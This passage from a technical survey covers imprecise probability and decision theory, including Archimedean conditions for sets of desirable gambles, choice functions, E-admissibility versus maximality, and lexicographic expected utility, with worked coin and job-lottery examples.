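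So L(f) is the minimum of P(f) over M, and a gamble is desirable exactly when every linear prevision in M gives it a positive expectation. Step 4 is a form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, the algebraic counterpart of separating a cone from a point by a hyperplane. De Bock credits the representation to Walley, who proved that a function on gambles has the three properties in step 2 if and only if it is the minimum over some non-empty set of linear previsions. M is also convex, and it is closed because if members of M converge on every gamble, their limit still gives each gamble g at least L(g).

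In the rain example, M contains the linear previsions that give rain a probability from 0.2 to 0.4. The lower prevision is 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. These prices sum to 0.8, so de Finetti's bettor, who must also sell at them, would suffer a sure loss. Here the person sells only above the upper prevision, −L(−f), which is 0.4 for the first ticket and 0.8 for the second.

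Whether the set of probabilities is closed matters here, as it did for the graduate's utilities. If the person instead considers only the probabilities strictly between 0.2 and 0.4 possible, buying the rain ticket for 0.2 has a positive expectation under each of them. The purchase is then desirable, but paying any more than 0.2 is not. The lower prevision is the same as before, so we can no longer tell from it that this purchase is desirable.

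The construction needs only options that one can add together and multiply by numbers, with some option serving as a guaranteed payoff of 1. Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, apply it to quantum measurements whose outcomes are payoffs in units of utility. Linear previsions then correspond to density operators, which describe a system whose quantum state may be uncertain. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) uses preferences among such measurements to derive a generalisation of Born's rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement outcomes.

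### When one linear prevision is enough

M has a single member exactly when the lower and upper previsions of every gamble coincide. The person then has one price for each gamble, which is the special case de Finetti's theory describes. *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2017) lists equivalent conditions on an Archimedean set. One is that whenever f is not desirable, ε − f is desirable for every ε > 0, so a person who does not want f will take the other side of it for any extra payment, however small. The person with a range of probabilities for rain violates this condition. They do not want the bet that pays 3 or loses 1, and they would not take the other side for an extra 0.1 either, since its expectation could then be as low as −0.5.

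Alternatively, one can require that when the sum of two gambles is desirable, at least one of the two is desirable. *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) shows that Archimedean sets of desirable gambles correspond one to one with lower previsions, and that those that also have a property of this kind correspond one to one with linear previsions.

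A complete strict preference also requires that, for every gamble f other than zero, either f or −f is desirable. De Cooman and Miranda (2014), in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, call such a set maximal, because adding any gamble would make it incoherent. A maximal set also leads to a single linear prevision P, since the person starts selling f at the price where they stop buying it. But with two or more states, it always violates the small-payment condition. Some gamble f other than zero has P(f) = 0, and either f or −f is desirable even though the person would not pay any positive amount for it. The expectation P therefore does not capture the person's strict preference between that gamble and the zero gamble.

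### Two sets with the same probabilities

With two states, each gamble is a point in the plane. Let (a, b) pay a if a coin lands heads and b if it lands tails, and compare two sets:

- D₁ contains every gamble with a + b > 0.
- D₂ contains the same gambles and also those with a + b = 0 and a > 0.

D₁ is the half-plane of gambles whose payoffs have a positive sum. It excludes its boundary, the line through (1, −1) and (−1, 1). D₂ adds the half of this line where the payoff on heads is positive. Both sets exclude zero, contain every gamble with two positive payoffs, and are closed under positive combinations. In D₂, a combination that includes any gamble from D₁ has a positive sum, and a combination of only boundary gambles has a sum of zero and a positive payoff on heads. Both sets are therefore coherent.

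They also give the same prices. A person with either set will pay any μ below (a + b)/2 for (a, b) and nothing above it. Some gambles in D₂ are desirable at the price (a + b)/2 itself, but this does not change the supremum. The lower and upper previsions are both (a + b)/2, so each set gives heads and tails probability one half each.

The gambles with a positive expectation under these probabilities are exactly those in D₁, so we cannot tell from the probabilities that a person with D₂ wants (1, −1). This gamble also violates the small-payment condition. After a payment of ε > 0 it becomes (1 − ε, −1 − ε), which lies outside D₂ because its payoffs sum to −2ε. But every gamble (a, b) in D₁ stays in D₁ after any payment smaller than (a + b)/2.

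The person with D₂ breaks ties like the bettor who favoured rain. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), whose version of the example has the second person favour tails, point out that conditional probabilities do not distinguish the two people either. Given heads, both value the gamble at a, and given tails, both value it at b.

D₁ contains neither (1, −1) nor (−1, 1), which could mean that the person is indifferent between these bets and nothing, or that they have no opinion. To distinguish these cases, Coussement and colleagues record acceptable gambles alongside desirable ones, and count a person as indifferent to f when they accept both f and −f.

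### Events of probability zero

The boundary can also record what a person would prefer if an event to which they give probability zero happened. One can test a person's preferences given an event B by offering gambles that are called off, with a payoff of zero, if B does not happen. The lower prevision of f given B is the supremum price at which the person would buy f on these terms. If B has positive lower probability, an Archimedean set gives the same result as applying Bayes' rule to every linear prevision in M and taking the minimum. If some member of M gives B probability zero, every called-off gamble has expectation zero under that member, so by De Bock's axioms an Archimedean set contains none of them, not even a free ticket that pays 1 if B happens.

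Walley's axioms avoid this last consequence. They make every gamble that cannot lose and might win desirable, and exempt these gambles from the small-payment condition. In 1955 Abner Shimony had objected that de Finetti's theory allows a person to turn down such a gamble, and proposed that every possible event should have a positive probability. Walley's axioms make the gamble desirable while still allowing zero probabilities, but this requires the exception to the Archimedean condition. Even so, an Archimedean set gives almost no guidance once an event of lower probability zero has happened, because the person will then pay for a gamble only up to the worst payoff that remains possible.

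De Cooman and Miranda give an example, restated here with two coins, of what the boundary can add. A person assigns probability zero to the first coin landing heads. One gamble wins 2 if both coins land heads, loses 1 if the first lands heads and the second tails, and is called off if the first lands tails. Its expectation is zero, so it is not in the Archimedean set. A larger coherent set with the same lower prevision also contains every gamble that is called off when the first coin lands tails and whose other two payoffs have a positive sum. If the first coin does land heads, the person with the Archimedean set takes the gamble only if paid at least 1, its largest loss. With the larger set, they treat the second coin as fair and will pay anything below 0.5 for the gamble.

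Such cases are common in statistics. If two quantities have a joint normal distribution, each exact value of the first has probability zero, but observing it still gives an informative normal distribution for the second. Statisticians handle this by specifying conditional probabilities separately, and a weaker Archimedean condition describes exactly when that is enough. For finitely many states, Zaffalon and Miranda require a desirable gamble to remain desirable after a small payment that is due only in states where its payoff is not zero. The larger set in the coin example meets this condition. After a payment of 0.1, the payoffs of 2 and −1 become 1.9 and −1.1, which still have a positive sum. D₂ does not meet it, because neither payoff of (1, −1) is zero, so the payment is due in both states. No collection of conditional lower previsions can represent the tie-breaking in D₂, but a second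 layer of probabilities can. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) develops this connection, and the section on lexicographic probabilities explains it.

### Incomplete preferences as desirable gambles

So far the utilities have been fixed. Zaffalon and Miranda (2017) remove this restriction by proving that desirable gambles and incomplete preferences among horse lotteries are two forms of the same theory. They allow any number of states but assume finitely many prizes, one of which is worse to receive for certain than any other option. Strict preference must be transitive and satisfy independence, and no option may be preferred to itself.

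The graduate who prefers a research post to a teaching post, and a teaching post to no post, illustrates the proof. Moving from one lottery to another changes the probabilities of these three outcomes by amounts that sum to zero, so the changes for the research post, r, and the teaching post, t, determine the change for no post, the worst outcome. The pair (r, t) can therefore be treated as a gamble with two states. The pairs that are improvements, together with all their positive multiples, form a coherent set in Walley's sense. The set excludes (0, 0), because no change is not an improvement. It includes every pair with no negative entry and at least one positive entry, because such a pair lowers the probability of the worst outcome. Independence and transitivity ensure that it is closed under positive combinations. If there are also uncertain states, each state has its own pair.

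Conversely, any coherent set determines a preference. Neither direction of the argument uses an Archimedean condition, which is needed only to represent the cone by expectations. If the teaching post has a utility u between 0.2 and 0.8, the pair (r, t) is improving when r + ut is positive for every u in this range. Dividing 1 and u by their sum gives weights that add up to 1, from 5/6 and 1/6 when u is 0.2 to 5/9 and 4/9 when u is 0.8. These weights form a closed set of linear previsions. They have the mathematical form of probabilities, but they measure how much the graduate values each post.

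The Archimedean axiom for lotteries is slightly too strong for this purpose. Suppose the graduate has no opinion about the relative value of the two posts, and prefers one lottery to another exactly when it makes neither post less likely and at least one more likely. They then prefer an even chance of the two posts to an even chance of the teaching post or nothing, and prefer that to nothing for certain. But if any chance of no post is mixed into the first lottery, the probability of the teaching post falls below one half, and the graduate no longer prefers the first lottery to the second. The axiom therefore excludes someone merely for having no opinion. Zaffalon and Miranda show that, with a worst outcome, the axiom allows this lack of opinion only when there is one state and there are two prizes.

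Their weak Archimedean condition exempts preferences of this obvious kind. For any other preference p ≻ q, it requires some mixture of p with the worst outcome to be better than q. Mixing in the worst outcome corresponds to the small payment, and the condition holds exactly when the corresponding set of gambles is Archimedean in Walley's sense. The original axiom also requires every gamble that cannot lose and might win to have a positive lower prevision. This is impossible with uncountably many states, because a probability can be positive on only countably many of them.

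The weak Archimedean condition requires an added worst outcome to be only finitely bad, but the existing preferences do not determine how bad. Suppose that someone's only preference is for the research post over the teaching post, and we add "no post" as a new worst outcome. Their preference does not determine how much risk of no post they would accept to get the research post instead of the teaching post. The smallest coherent extension of their preferences includes no such risk, so it violates even the weak condition. An extension that allows risks below 1% can satisfy the condition, but so can a smaller one that allows only risks below 0.5%, and there is always a smaller one still. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that, unless there were no preferences to begin with, the smallest extension is never weakly Archimedean and there is no smallest weakly Archimedean extension. Seidenfeld and colleagues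 could add a worst prize without this difficulty because their condition on limits does not require the set of utilities to be closed.

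## Choice functions: Archimedean conditions when choice is not made in pairs

Suppose someone is sure that a coin is biased but has no idea in which direction or by how much, so they consider every probability of heads possible except one half. As before, let (a, b) be the gamble that pays a on heads and b on tails. Whatever the bias, either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) has a positive expectation. This person therefore knows that one of the bets is better than nothing, but they don't know which one, so they find neither desirable.

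A set of desirable gambles cannot represent this belief. Any gamble whose expectation is positive when heads has probability 0.4 and when it has probability 0.6 also has a positive expectation at 0.5, so ruling out 0.5 makes no further gamble desirable. The person therefore finds the same gambles desirable as someone with no opinion about the coin. The two people differ only when they have more than two options. If they may take either bet or neither, only the person who believes the coin is biased can rule out taking neither.

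De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, credit Seidenfeld with long insisting that pairwise comparisons are too weak a basis for imprecise beliefs. A set of desirable gambles joins judgements by "and" (this gamble is desirable and so is that one), while choice functions also allow "or" (at least one of the two is desirable).

### Option sets that contain a desirable gamble

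A choice function C assigns to every finite set A of gambles the subset C(A) of gambles that the person does not reject. The gambles in C(A) may be equally good or unranked. For De Bock, a person who rejects u from A is convinced that some other gamble v in A is better than u, perhaps without knowing which. Since v is better than u exactly when v − u is desirable, rejecting u means judging that at least one of the differences v − u is desirable.

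A desirable option set is a finite set of gambles that, in the person's judgement, contains at least one desirable gamble. A choice function yields a collection of such sets, and the collection yields the choice function again:

- A is a desirable option set if the person rejects the zero gamble when they can have it or any gamble in A.
- The person rejects u from A if the differences v − u, for all the other options v in A, form a desirable option set.

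The translation works only if adding the same gamble to every option leaves the choice unchanged. For the person who believes in the bias, the pair (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is a desirable option set, but neither bet is desirable on its own.

De Bock derives the coherence conditions for these collections from those for desirable gambles. The set that contains only the zero gamble is not a desirable option set, and removing the zero gamble from a desirable option set leaves a desirable option set. A single gamble that pays at least some fixed positive amount in every state forms a desirable option set, and adding gambles to a desirable option set yields another. Finally, if A and B are desirable option sets, and for each u in A and v in B we pick a combination λu + μv, where λ and μ are non-negative and not both zero, then the combinations picked form a desirable option set.

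This holds because some u in A and some v in B are both desirable, so the combination picked for that pair is desirable too. For example, if a or b is desirable, and c or d is desirable, then at least one of a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d is desirable. The weights may differ from pair to pair, so the condition lets a person reason by cases without knowing which case holds.

### A known payment and an unknown one

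The Archimedean condition for gambles requires a desirable gamble to remain desirable after some small payment. De Bock carries it over to option sets in two ways. The more direct one, which he calls strong Archimedeanity, subtracts one amount from everything:

If A is a desirable option set, then for some number ε > 0, subtracting ε from every gamble in A gives another desirable option set.

A coherent collection has this property exactly when some non-empty closed set of lower previsions represents it. Representation means that an option set A is desirable if and only if every lower prevision in the closed set gives at least one gamble in A a positive value. As before, lower previsions converge if their values converge for every gamble.

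Both directions have short proofs. Suppose that a closed set of lower previsions represents the collection, and let A be a desirable option set. The highest value that a lower prevision gives to any gamble in A varies continuously with the lower prevision and is positive throughout the set. Because the values of each gamble are bounded by its payoffs, this highest value has a positive minimum on the set, and subtracting half of that minimum from every gamble in A leaves a desirable option set. Conversely, assume the strong condition, and take a limit of lower previsions that each give some gamble in every desirable option set a positive value. The limit gives some gamble in every such set a value of at least zero. For any desirable option set A, the strong condition provides an ε > 0 such that the gambles u − ε, with u in A, also form a desirable option set, so the limit gives some u in A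 a value of at least ε. The set of these lower previsions therefore contains its limits and is closed.

The belief that the coin is biased fails the strong condition. If heads has probability p, the two bets have expectations 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p. The larger is |2p − 1|, which is positive unless p is one half. A payment of ε reduces it to |2p − 1| − ε, which is not positive when p is within ε/2 of one half. A payment of 0.1 therefore fails for probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, and a payment of 0.01 fails for those from 0.495 to 0.505. No payment works for every possible bias, just as no mixture worked for every utility in the graduate's open range. To satisfy the strong condition, the person would have to rule out an interval around one half, which is a much stronger belief than that the coin is not fair.

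De Bock argues that the strong condition confuses two things a person might believe. Someone can be convinced that one of the bets is worth some positive payment without being convinced of any particular payment. The weaker condition, which he calls simply Archimedean, uses only what follows from the existence of suitable payments:

1. Assign some positive payment ε(A) to every desirable option set A, in any way at all.
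2. Subtract ε(A) from every gamble in A, and do the same for all the other desirable option sets.
3. Use the coherence conditions to derive every further option set that must be desirable if all the reduced sets are. If the reduced sets contradict each other, count every option set as derived.
4. If a set B can be derived whichever payments step 1 assigns, then B must already be a desirable option set.

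The person believes that some assignment of payments is correct. Anything that follows from every possible assignment also follows from the correct one, so the person can accept it without knowing which assignment is correct. De Bock proves that a coherent collection satisfies this condition exactly when some non-empty set of lower previsions, closed or not, represents it.

The biased coin now passes because the payments can be chosen separately for each probability. For any probability p other than one half, every desirable option set contains a gamble with a positive expectation under p. If the payment for each set is half the highest expectation in it under p, each reduced set still contains a gamble with a positive expectation under p, and so does every set derived from the reduced sets. A set B that follows from all assignments therefore contains such a gamble for every p other than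 one half, so B is already a desirable option set.

The weaker condition still excludes infinitely small preferences. The person with the set D₂ thinks the coin is fair and breaks ties in favour of heads, so they want (1, −1), and they also want (−1 + δ, 1) for every δ > 0. Whatever payment ε step 1 assigns to (1, −1), we can choose a δ smaller than ε. After both payments, the two gambles add up to a loss on both heads and tails, so they cannot both be desirable. Every assignment thus leads to a contradiction. By step 4, every option set would then have to be desirable, including the one that contains only zero, which coherence forbids.

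### E-admissibility and maximality

A set of lower previsions is in effect a set of sets of probabilities. De Bock adds further conditions one at a time to obtain rules that use a single set of linear previsions.

A choice function is mixing if removing mixtures of the other options never rescues an option. If the person rejects u from a set that includes a mixture of some of its other members, they still reject u when the mixture is no longer available. A choice function is binary if pairwise choices determine all the others: the person keeps u in A exactly when they would keep u in a choice between u and v, for every other v in A. For an Archimedean choice function, De Bock proves the following:

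- It is mixing if and only if it is E-admissibility for some non-empty set of linear previsions. The person keeps the options that have the highest expectation under at least one member of the set.
- It is binary if and only if it is maximality for some non-empty set of linear previsions. The person rejects u only if some single option v has a higher expectation than u under every member of the set.
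- It is both mixing and binary if and only if the person maximises expectation under one linear prevision.

E-admissibility and maximality give different results when the options are a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, and 0.4 for certain. Suppose every probability p of heads is possible. The bets have expectations p and 1 − p, and the larger of these is at least 0.5, so E-admissibility rejects the certain 0.4 because it is never best. Maximality keeps it because neither bet is better for every p. The bet on heads is worse when p is 0.2, and the bet on tails is worse when p is 0.8.

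E-admissibility is not binary here, because it keeps the certain 0.4 against either bet alone but rejects it against both together. Maximality is not mixing. The even mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so it beats 0.4 under every probability. Maximality therefore rejects the certain 0.4 when the mixture is added as a fourth option, but keeps it when the mixture is removed. Someone who can toss a second coin, known to be fair, to decide which bet to take can produce the mixture themselves, and then even maximality rejects the 0.4.

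Under mixing, any lower prevision L that gives a positive value to at least one gamble in every desirable option set must be linear. For any gamble u, let w be u − L(u), so that L(w) = 0. For every ε > 0, the certain payoff ε/2 is desirable, so the gambles w, ε − w and ε/2 form a desirable option set. Since ε/2 is the even mixture of the other two, mixing implies that w and ε − w form a desirable option set by themselves. L(w) is zero, so L(ε − w) must be positive, which means that the upper prevision of w is below ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the upper prevision of w is also zero. The buying and selling prices of every gamble u therefore coincide, so L is a linear prevision.

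Maximality does not require the lower previsions to be linear. For a closed set of linear previsions, a single lower prevision, the minimum of their expectations, determines every choice, because v has a higher expectation than u under every prevision in the set exactly when this minimum is positive for v − u.

The set of linear previsions also means something different under each rule. Removing one half from the set of all possible probabilities of heads makes no difference under maximality, because every pairwise preference stays the same, but under E-admissibility it lets someone rule out declining both bets. *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* warns against confusing the sets that Walley derived from pairwise preferences with those that the philosopher Isaac Levi used for E-admissibility.

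### Paying for irrelevant information

De Bock and de Cooman take from Seidenfeld a requirement that favours E-admissibility as the rule for a person with several probabilities. It says that if two events are independent, it is unreasonable to pay to learn about one of them in order to choose between bets on the other. Their example uses a patient in a Brussels hospital and the weather at the South Pole.

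In a numerical version of their illustration, an antibiotic is worth 1 if the patient's infection is bacterial and −1 if it is viral, and an antiviral drug is worth the reverse. The third option is to pay 0.1 for a report on whether it is snowing at the South Pole, then give the antibiotic if it is and the antiviral if not. One consultant assigns a probability of 0.2 to a bacterial infection and 0.2 to snow, another assigns 0.8 to each, and both consultants treat the two events as independent.

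| Option | Expectation if both probabilities are 0.2 | Expectation if both are 0.8 | Expectation under the average of the two opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Antiviral | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Pay for the weather report | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Each consultant thinks one of the drugs is better than paying for the report, but they disagree about which. E-admissibility applied to their two opinions therefore rejects the report. Maximality keeps it, since neither drug is better than the report according to both opinions.

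The last column shows why the set of probabilities should not always be convex. Averaging the opinions gives each event a probability of 0.5 but gives both occurring a probability of 0.34, not the 0.25 that independence requires. Under the average opinion, snow is evidence of a bacterial infection, and the report is worth its price. If the set includes the average, even E-admissibility allows the person to buy the report. Levi argued for E-admissibility only with convex sets, and Seidenfeld uses such examples to cast doubt on that restriction. De Bock's theorem allows sets of any shape.

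De Bock and de Cooman find that the requirement has strong consequences in their framework and suggest that it might support E-admissibility and mixing choice functions. *Lexicographic choice functions* notes that maximality is the most cautious of the coherent choice functions that agree with a person's pairwise preferences, since it rejects an option only when those preferences require it. A defender of maximality can cite this in reply, but the reply works only for someone whose judgements are all pairwise preferences. Maximality is cautious because it leaves out other judgements, such as the consultants' shared judgement that the report is not worth buying.

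### Limits of sets, and options without constants

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had characterised E-admissibility for horse lotteries in 2010, with both the probabilities and the utilities left open. Their Archimedean condition, which *Lexicographic choice functions* restates, extends their 1995 condition on limits from single lotteries to sets. Write A ≺ B if the person rejects every option in A when they may choose from A and B together. Suppose that sets Aₙ converge to A and sets Bₙ converge to B, and that Aₙ ≺ Bₙ for every n. Then for any set E:

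- If B ≺ E, then A ≺ E.
- If E ≺ A, then E ≺ B.

Together with the other axioms, which include a form of mixing, the Archimedean condition yields a set of pairs, each with a probability and a utility. The person keeps an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair.

The condition handles the biased coin without a construction like De Bock's. As with the 1995 condition, one can check it under each probability separately, so it needs no common margin. An advantage of De Bock's condition is that he derives it from a simple principle about single gambles, though he admits that the resulting condition is perhaps the least intuitive part of his theory.

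Subtracting a payment requires the options to include constant payoffs, which they don't always do. Among the differences between horse lotteries, for example, the only constant is zero, because the changes in probability sum to zero in each state. Zaffalon and Miranda avoided the problem by leaving out the worst prize. Singling out one prize seems somewhat arbitrary to de Cooman (2020), who in *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces* instead declares some option to be constant for the purposes of the representation. With a better and a worse prize, one unit could be the change from getting the worse prize for certain to getting the better one for certain.

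De Cooman's options belong to a Banach space, a vector space with a measure of length in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to each other has a limit. He replaces lower previsions with bounded functions that behave like them. De Cooman defines the Archimedean condition directly through these functions, whereas De Bock builds it from desirability. De Cooman's theorems again characterise E-admissibility and maximality, and they apply to horse lotteries and quantum measurements as well as gambles. He considers the axioms more transparent than those of 2010.

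### Choice without an Archimedean condition

Without any Archimedean condition, coherent choice can still be represented, but by sets of desirable gambles instead of lower previsions. *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* proves that a collection of desirable option sets is coherent if and only if there is a non-empty family of coherent sets of desirable gambles such that an option set A is desirable exactly when it has an element in common with every set in the family. The person keeps an option if, according to at least one set in the family, no other option is better. This is E-admissibility with expectations replaced by any coherent strict preferences.

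Suppose a person is sure that a coin favours one side, but by less than any positive amount. Let the family contain D₂, which breaks ties in favour of heads, and its mirror image, which breaks them in favour of tails. The pair (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is then a desirable option set, as it was for the person who believed in an ordinary bias. But this person also wants (1.1, −0.9), because its payoffs have a positive sum, while the person who believed in an ordinary bias does not, because they think the coin might be heavily biased towards tails.

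Further conditions narrow the family. If, for every gamble u other than zero, u and −u together form a desirable option set, then the family can consist of maximal sets, which rank every two different gambles. If the choice function is mixing, each set in the family can be mixing too. A set is mixing if the gambles outside it are closed under positive combinations, as those inside are. *Lexicographic choice functions* calls such sets lexicographic. The set for a person with no opinion about the coin is not lexicographic, because (−1, 2) and (2, −1) lie outside it but their sum (1, 1) lies inside.

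Lexicographic sets get their name from a theorem for finitely many states. If every gamble that cannot lose and might win is desirable, the lexicographic sets are exactly those that come from a list of probabilities in which each state has positive probability under at least one member. The person compares two gambles by their expectations under the first probability, breaks ties by the second, and so on. Dropping the Archimedean condition from the characterisation of E-admissibility therefore replaces single probabilities with lists of probabilities.

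With two states, a lexicographic set either contains only the gambles with a positive expectation, like D₁, or breaks every tie and so gives a complete ranking, like D₂. With three states, it can break some ties and leave others. Suppose someone first gives all three states equal probability and then breaks ties by giving the first two states probability one half each. They want (1, 1, −2), whose expectations are 0 and then 1, although they would pay nothing for it. But (1, −1, 0) has an expectation of zero both times, so they want neither it nor its opposite.

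In *Lexicographic choice functions without archimedeanicity*, Van Camp, Miranda and de Cooman had earlier asked whether every choice function that satisfies the axioms of 2010, apart from the Archimedean one, arises from a set of lexicographic choice functions. Their version of the axioms included mixing, which they called convexity, but not the condition about combinations from two option sets. They proved that mixing is necessary for this representation and showed by counterexample that it is not sufficient.

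The counterexample uses two gambles on a coin, f = (−1, 1) and g = (1, −2). A person choosing among f, g and the zero gamble keeps the zero gamble, but rejects it if the tails payoff of either f or g increases by any positive amount. This violates a mild continuity condition that Van Camp and colleagues call weakly Archimedean, which every set of lexicographic choice functions satisfies. They left open which further axiom would guarantee the representation, but suspected that the continuity condition would be important.

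The condition about combinations is enough. Let f′ = (−1, 1.1) and g′ = (1, −1.9) be the gambles f and g after an improvement of 0.1. The person judges that f or g′ is desirable, and that f′ or g is desirable. But f′ plus 0.9 units of g′ is (−0.1, −0.61), a loss in both states, so f′ and g′ cannot both be desirable. If f is not desirable, then g′ is, so f′ is not, and therefore g is. So f or g is desirable, and the person ought to reject the zero gamble. The representation therefore needs a condition that allows two "or" judgements to be combined case by case, but it does not need a continuity condition.

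### Infinite option sets

De Bock's weaker condition is complicated largely because his option sets are finite. If u is desirable, the Archimedean condition for gambles implies that at least one of the gambles u − ε, for all ε > 0, is desirable too. That would be a natural judgement about an option set, but the set is infinite. De Bock (2020), in *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders*, admits infinite sets and can then state the condition directly:

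For a set of gambles M and a gamble u, if M ∪ {u} is a desirable option set, then so is M ∪ {u − ε : ε > 0}.

Applying the rule to each bet in turn implies that, for the biased coin, the infinite set of all reduced versions of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) contains a desirable gamble. This holds for every probability other than one half. Together with the other coherence conditions, the rule yields a representation by an arbitrary set of lower previsions. However, it also allows a person to reject every option. For example, someone who must name a whole number and prefers higher ones has a reason to reject each of them, since there is always a higher one.

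These theorems also let a person combine infinitely many "or" judgements in one inference. Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Results about Sets of Desirable Gamble Sets*, allows infinite option sets but rejects this step, because a person may be unable to consider infinitely many sets at once, or to assume more than finitely many things about which of their members are desirable. The representation then uses a filter, a collection of claims about which set of desirable gambles is the right one. A filter contains whatever follows from any of its claims and the conjunction of any two of them, but no contradiction. De Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock (2023), in *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation*, independently reached a similar result for any objects whose desirability one can infer from that of others. They show that inferences from infinitely many option sets again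 give a representation by a family of sets of desirable gambles, while inferences from finitely many give one by filters.

The difference matters for the Archimedean condition. Suppose (1, −1) has expectation 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on under a sequence of coins, and a person counts an option set as desirable if it contains a gamble with a positive expectation under all but finitely many of these coins. Their judgements satisfy every finite coherence condition. They also satisfy De Bock's simple rule, because under each coin a gamble with a positive expectation still has one after some positive payment is subtracted. The person judges that (1, −1) is worth some positive payment, but for every n they would also take the other side of the bet for an extra 1/n.

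Any finite number of these judgements fits some coin in the sequence, but no coin fits them all. If (1, −1) were worth a payment of ε, taking the other side for less than ε would be a bad bargain. A contradiction therefore follows from all the judgements together, but never from finitely many of them. In choices from finite sets, this person behaves exactly like the one who thinks the coin is fair and breaks ties in favour of heads, because (a, b) belongs to D₂ exactly when it has a positive expectation under all but finitely many of the coins. The simple rule therefore excludes infinitely small preferences only for someone who can reason from infinitely many judgements at once.

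## Lexicographic utility: expected utility theory without the Archimedean axiom

If a complete preference among lotteries satisfies independence but not the Archimedean axiom, no single expected utility represents it, but a list of them does. The person compares two lotteries by the first utility on the list, uses the second to break ties in the first, uses the third to break any ties that remain, and so on. Pedersen and Alexander note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered such utilities. Melvin Hausner published the general theorem in 1954. For two or more outcomes, but finitely many, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state it in roughly this form:

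A preference among lotteries over n outcomes satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are expected utilities u₁, …, u_K, with K at most n − 1, such that p ≻ q exactly when uₖ(p) > uₖ(q) for the first k at which uₖ(p) and uₖ(q) differ.

Without the Archimedean axiom, independence has to be assumed for indifference as well as for strict preference. Suppose someone ranks lotteries over a holiday, a coat and an umbrella by the chance of the holiday, and breaks ties by the chance of the coat only when there is some chance of the holiday. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes a strict preference between them. But this person is indifferent between the coat and the umbrella, and prefers the coat when each is mixed half and half with the holiday. No list of expected utilities can represent these preferences, because the coat and the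 umbrella would need the same utilities, and the two mixtures would then have the same expected utilities too.

### A preference with two utilities

Suppose the graduate now has complete preferences and cares infinitely more about the research post than about the teaching post. The research post has utilities (1, 0), the teaching post (0, 1) and no post (0, 0). The two utilities of a lottery are then its chance of the research post and its chance of the teaching post. Here are five lotteries, from best to worst:

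| Lottery | Research post | Teaching post | No post | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 0% | 79% | (0.21, 0) |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0% | (0.20, 0.80) |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% | (0.20, 0.30) |
| D | 0% | 100% | 0% | (0, 1) |
| E | 0% | 60% | 40% | (0, 0.60) |

The second utility decides only two of the ten comparisons, B against C and D against E. In the other eight, the chances of the research post differ, so the teaching post is irrelevant. The graduate therefore prefers A to B, although B guarantees a post and A will probably leave them with none.

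The first utility need not be the probability of a single outcome. For the tie-breaking contractor, the $100,000 profit has utilities (1, 1), the $50,000 profit (0.8, 0) and the loss (0, 0). A gamble with an 80% chance of the $100,000 profit and a 20% chance of the loss has expected utilities (0.8, 0.8). The contractor prefers it to a certain $50,000 because the two tie on the first utility and the gamble is higher on the second.

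Economists and philosophers have used such lists to describe goals that take priority over everything else. Blume and colleagues describe a proposal by John Chipman in which someone first maximises the chance of reaching some level of wealth, say $1 million, and breaks ties by an ordinary expected utility. This person may buy a lottery ticket because it is their only chance of reaching $1 million. They may also insure their house, if insurance leaves that chance unchanged and raises their expected utility. Chipman offered this to explain why the same people gamble and buy insurance. However, the proposal also implies that this person would give up almost everything they own for a one-in-a-billion chance of $1 million, if they had no other chance of reaching it.

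### From classes of differences to a list of utilities

Each place on the list corresponds to an order of magnitude among preference differences. Let x ≻ y and s ≻ t. In McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, the step from y up to x is infinitely larger than the step from t up to s if

εx + (1−ε)t ≻ εy + (1−ε)s for every ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1.

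Under this condition, even a tiny chance of having x instead of y makes up for an almost certain chance of having t instead of s. For the graduate, the step from no post to the research post is infinitely larger than the step from no post to the teaching post. If neither of two steps is infinitely larger than the other, they are finitely comparable and belong to the same Archimedean class. When the preference is complete, the classes are ranked from largest to smallest. The graduate has two classes: steps that change the chance of the research post, and steps that change only the chance of the teaching post.

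For finitely many outcomes, with a best outcome b better than a worst outcome w, the utilities can be built as follows.

1. Measure every lottery against the largest step. As in the proof of the expected utility theorem, each lottery p has a threshold u₁(p). Mixtures of b and w that give b a higher chance than this are better than p, and mixtures that give b a lower chance are worse. Without the Archimedean axiom, the mixture at the threshold may not be exactly as good as p, but u₁ is still linear. For the graduate, the teaching post has threshold 0, because any chance of the research post is better.
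2. Find what the first utility misses. Two lotteries have the same threshold exactly when they are equally good or the step between them is infinitely smaller than the step from w to b. Sums and multiples of such changes in probability also leave u₁ unchanged.
3. Measure these remaining changes. Unless the person is indifferent to all of them, choose an improvement from the largest remaining class and measure the others against it. The result is a linear function u₂ on the changes that leave u₁ the same.
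4. Extend u₂ to all lotteries. Any linear extension will do, since the person uses u₂ only when u₁ is tied.
5. Repeat until the person is indifferent to every change that remains.

With n outcomes, the changes in probability have n − 1 dimensions, because they must sum to zero. The changes that leave u₁ the same have one dimension fewer, those that leave both u₁ and u₂ the same have two fewer, and so on. The process therefore stops after at most n − 1 utilities.

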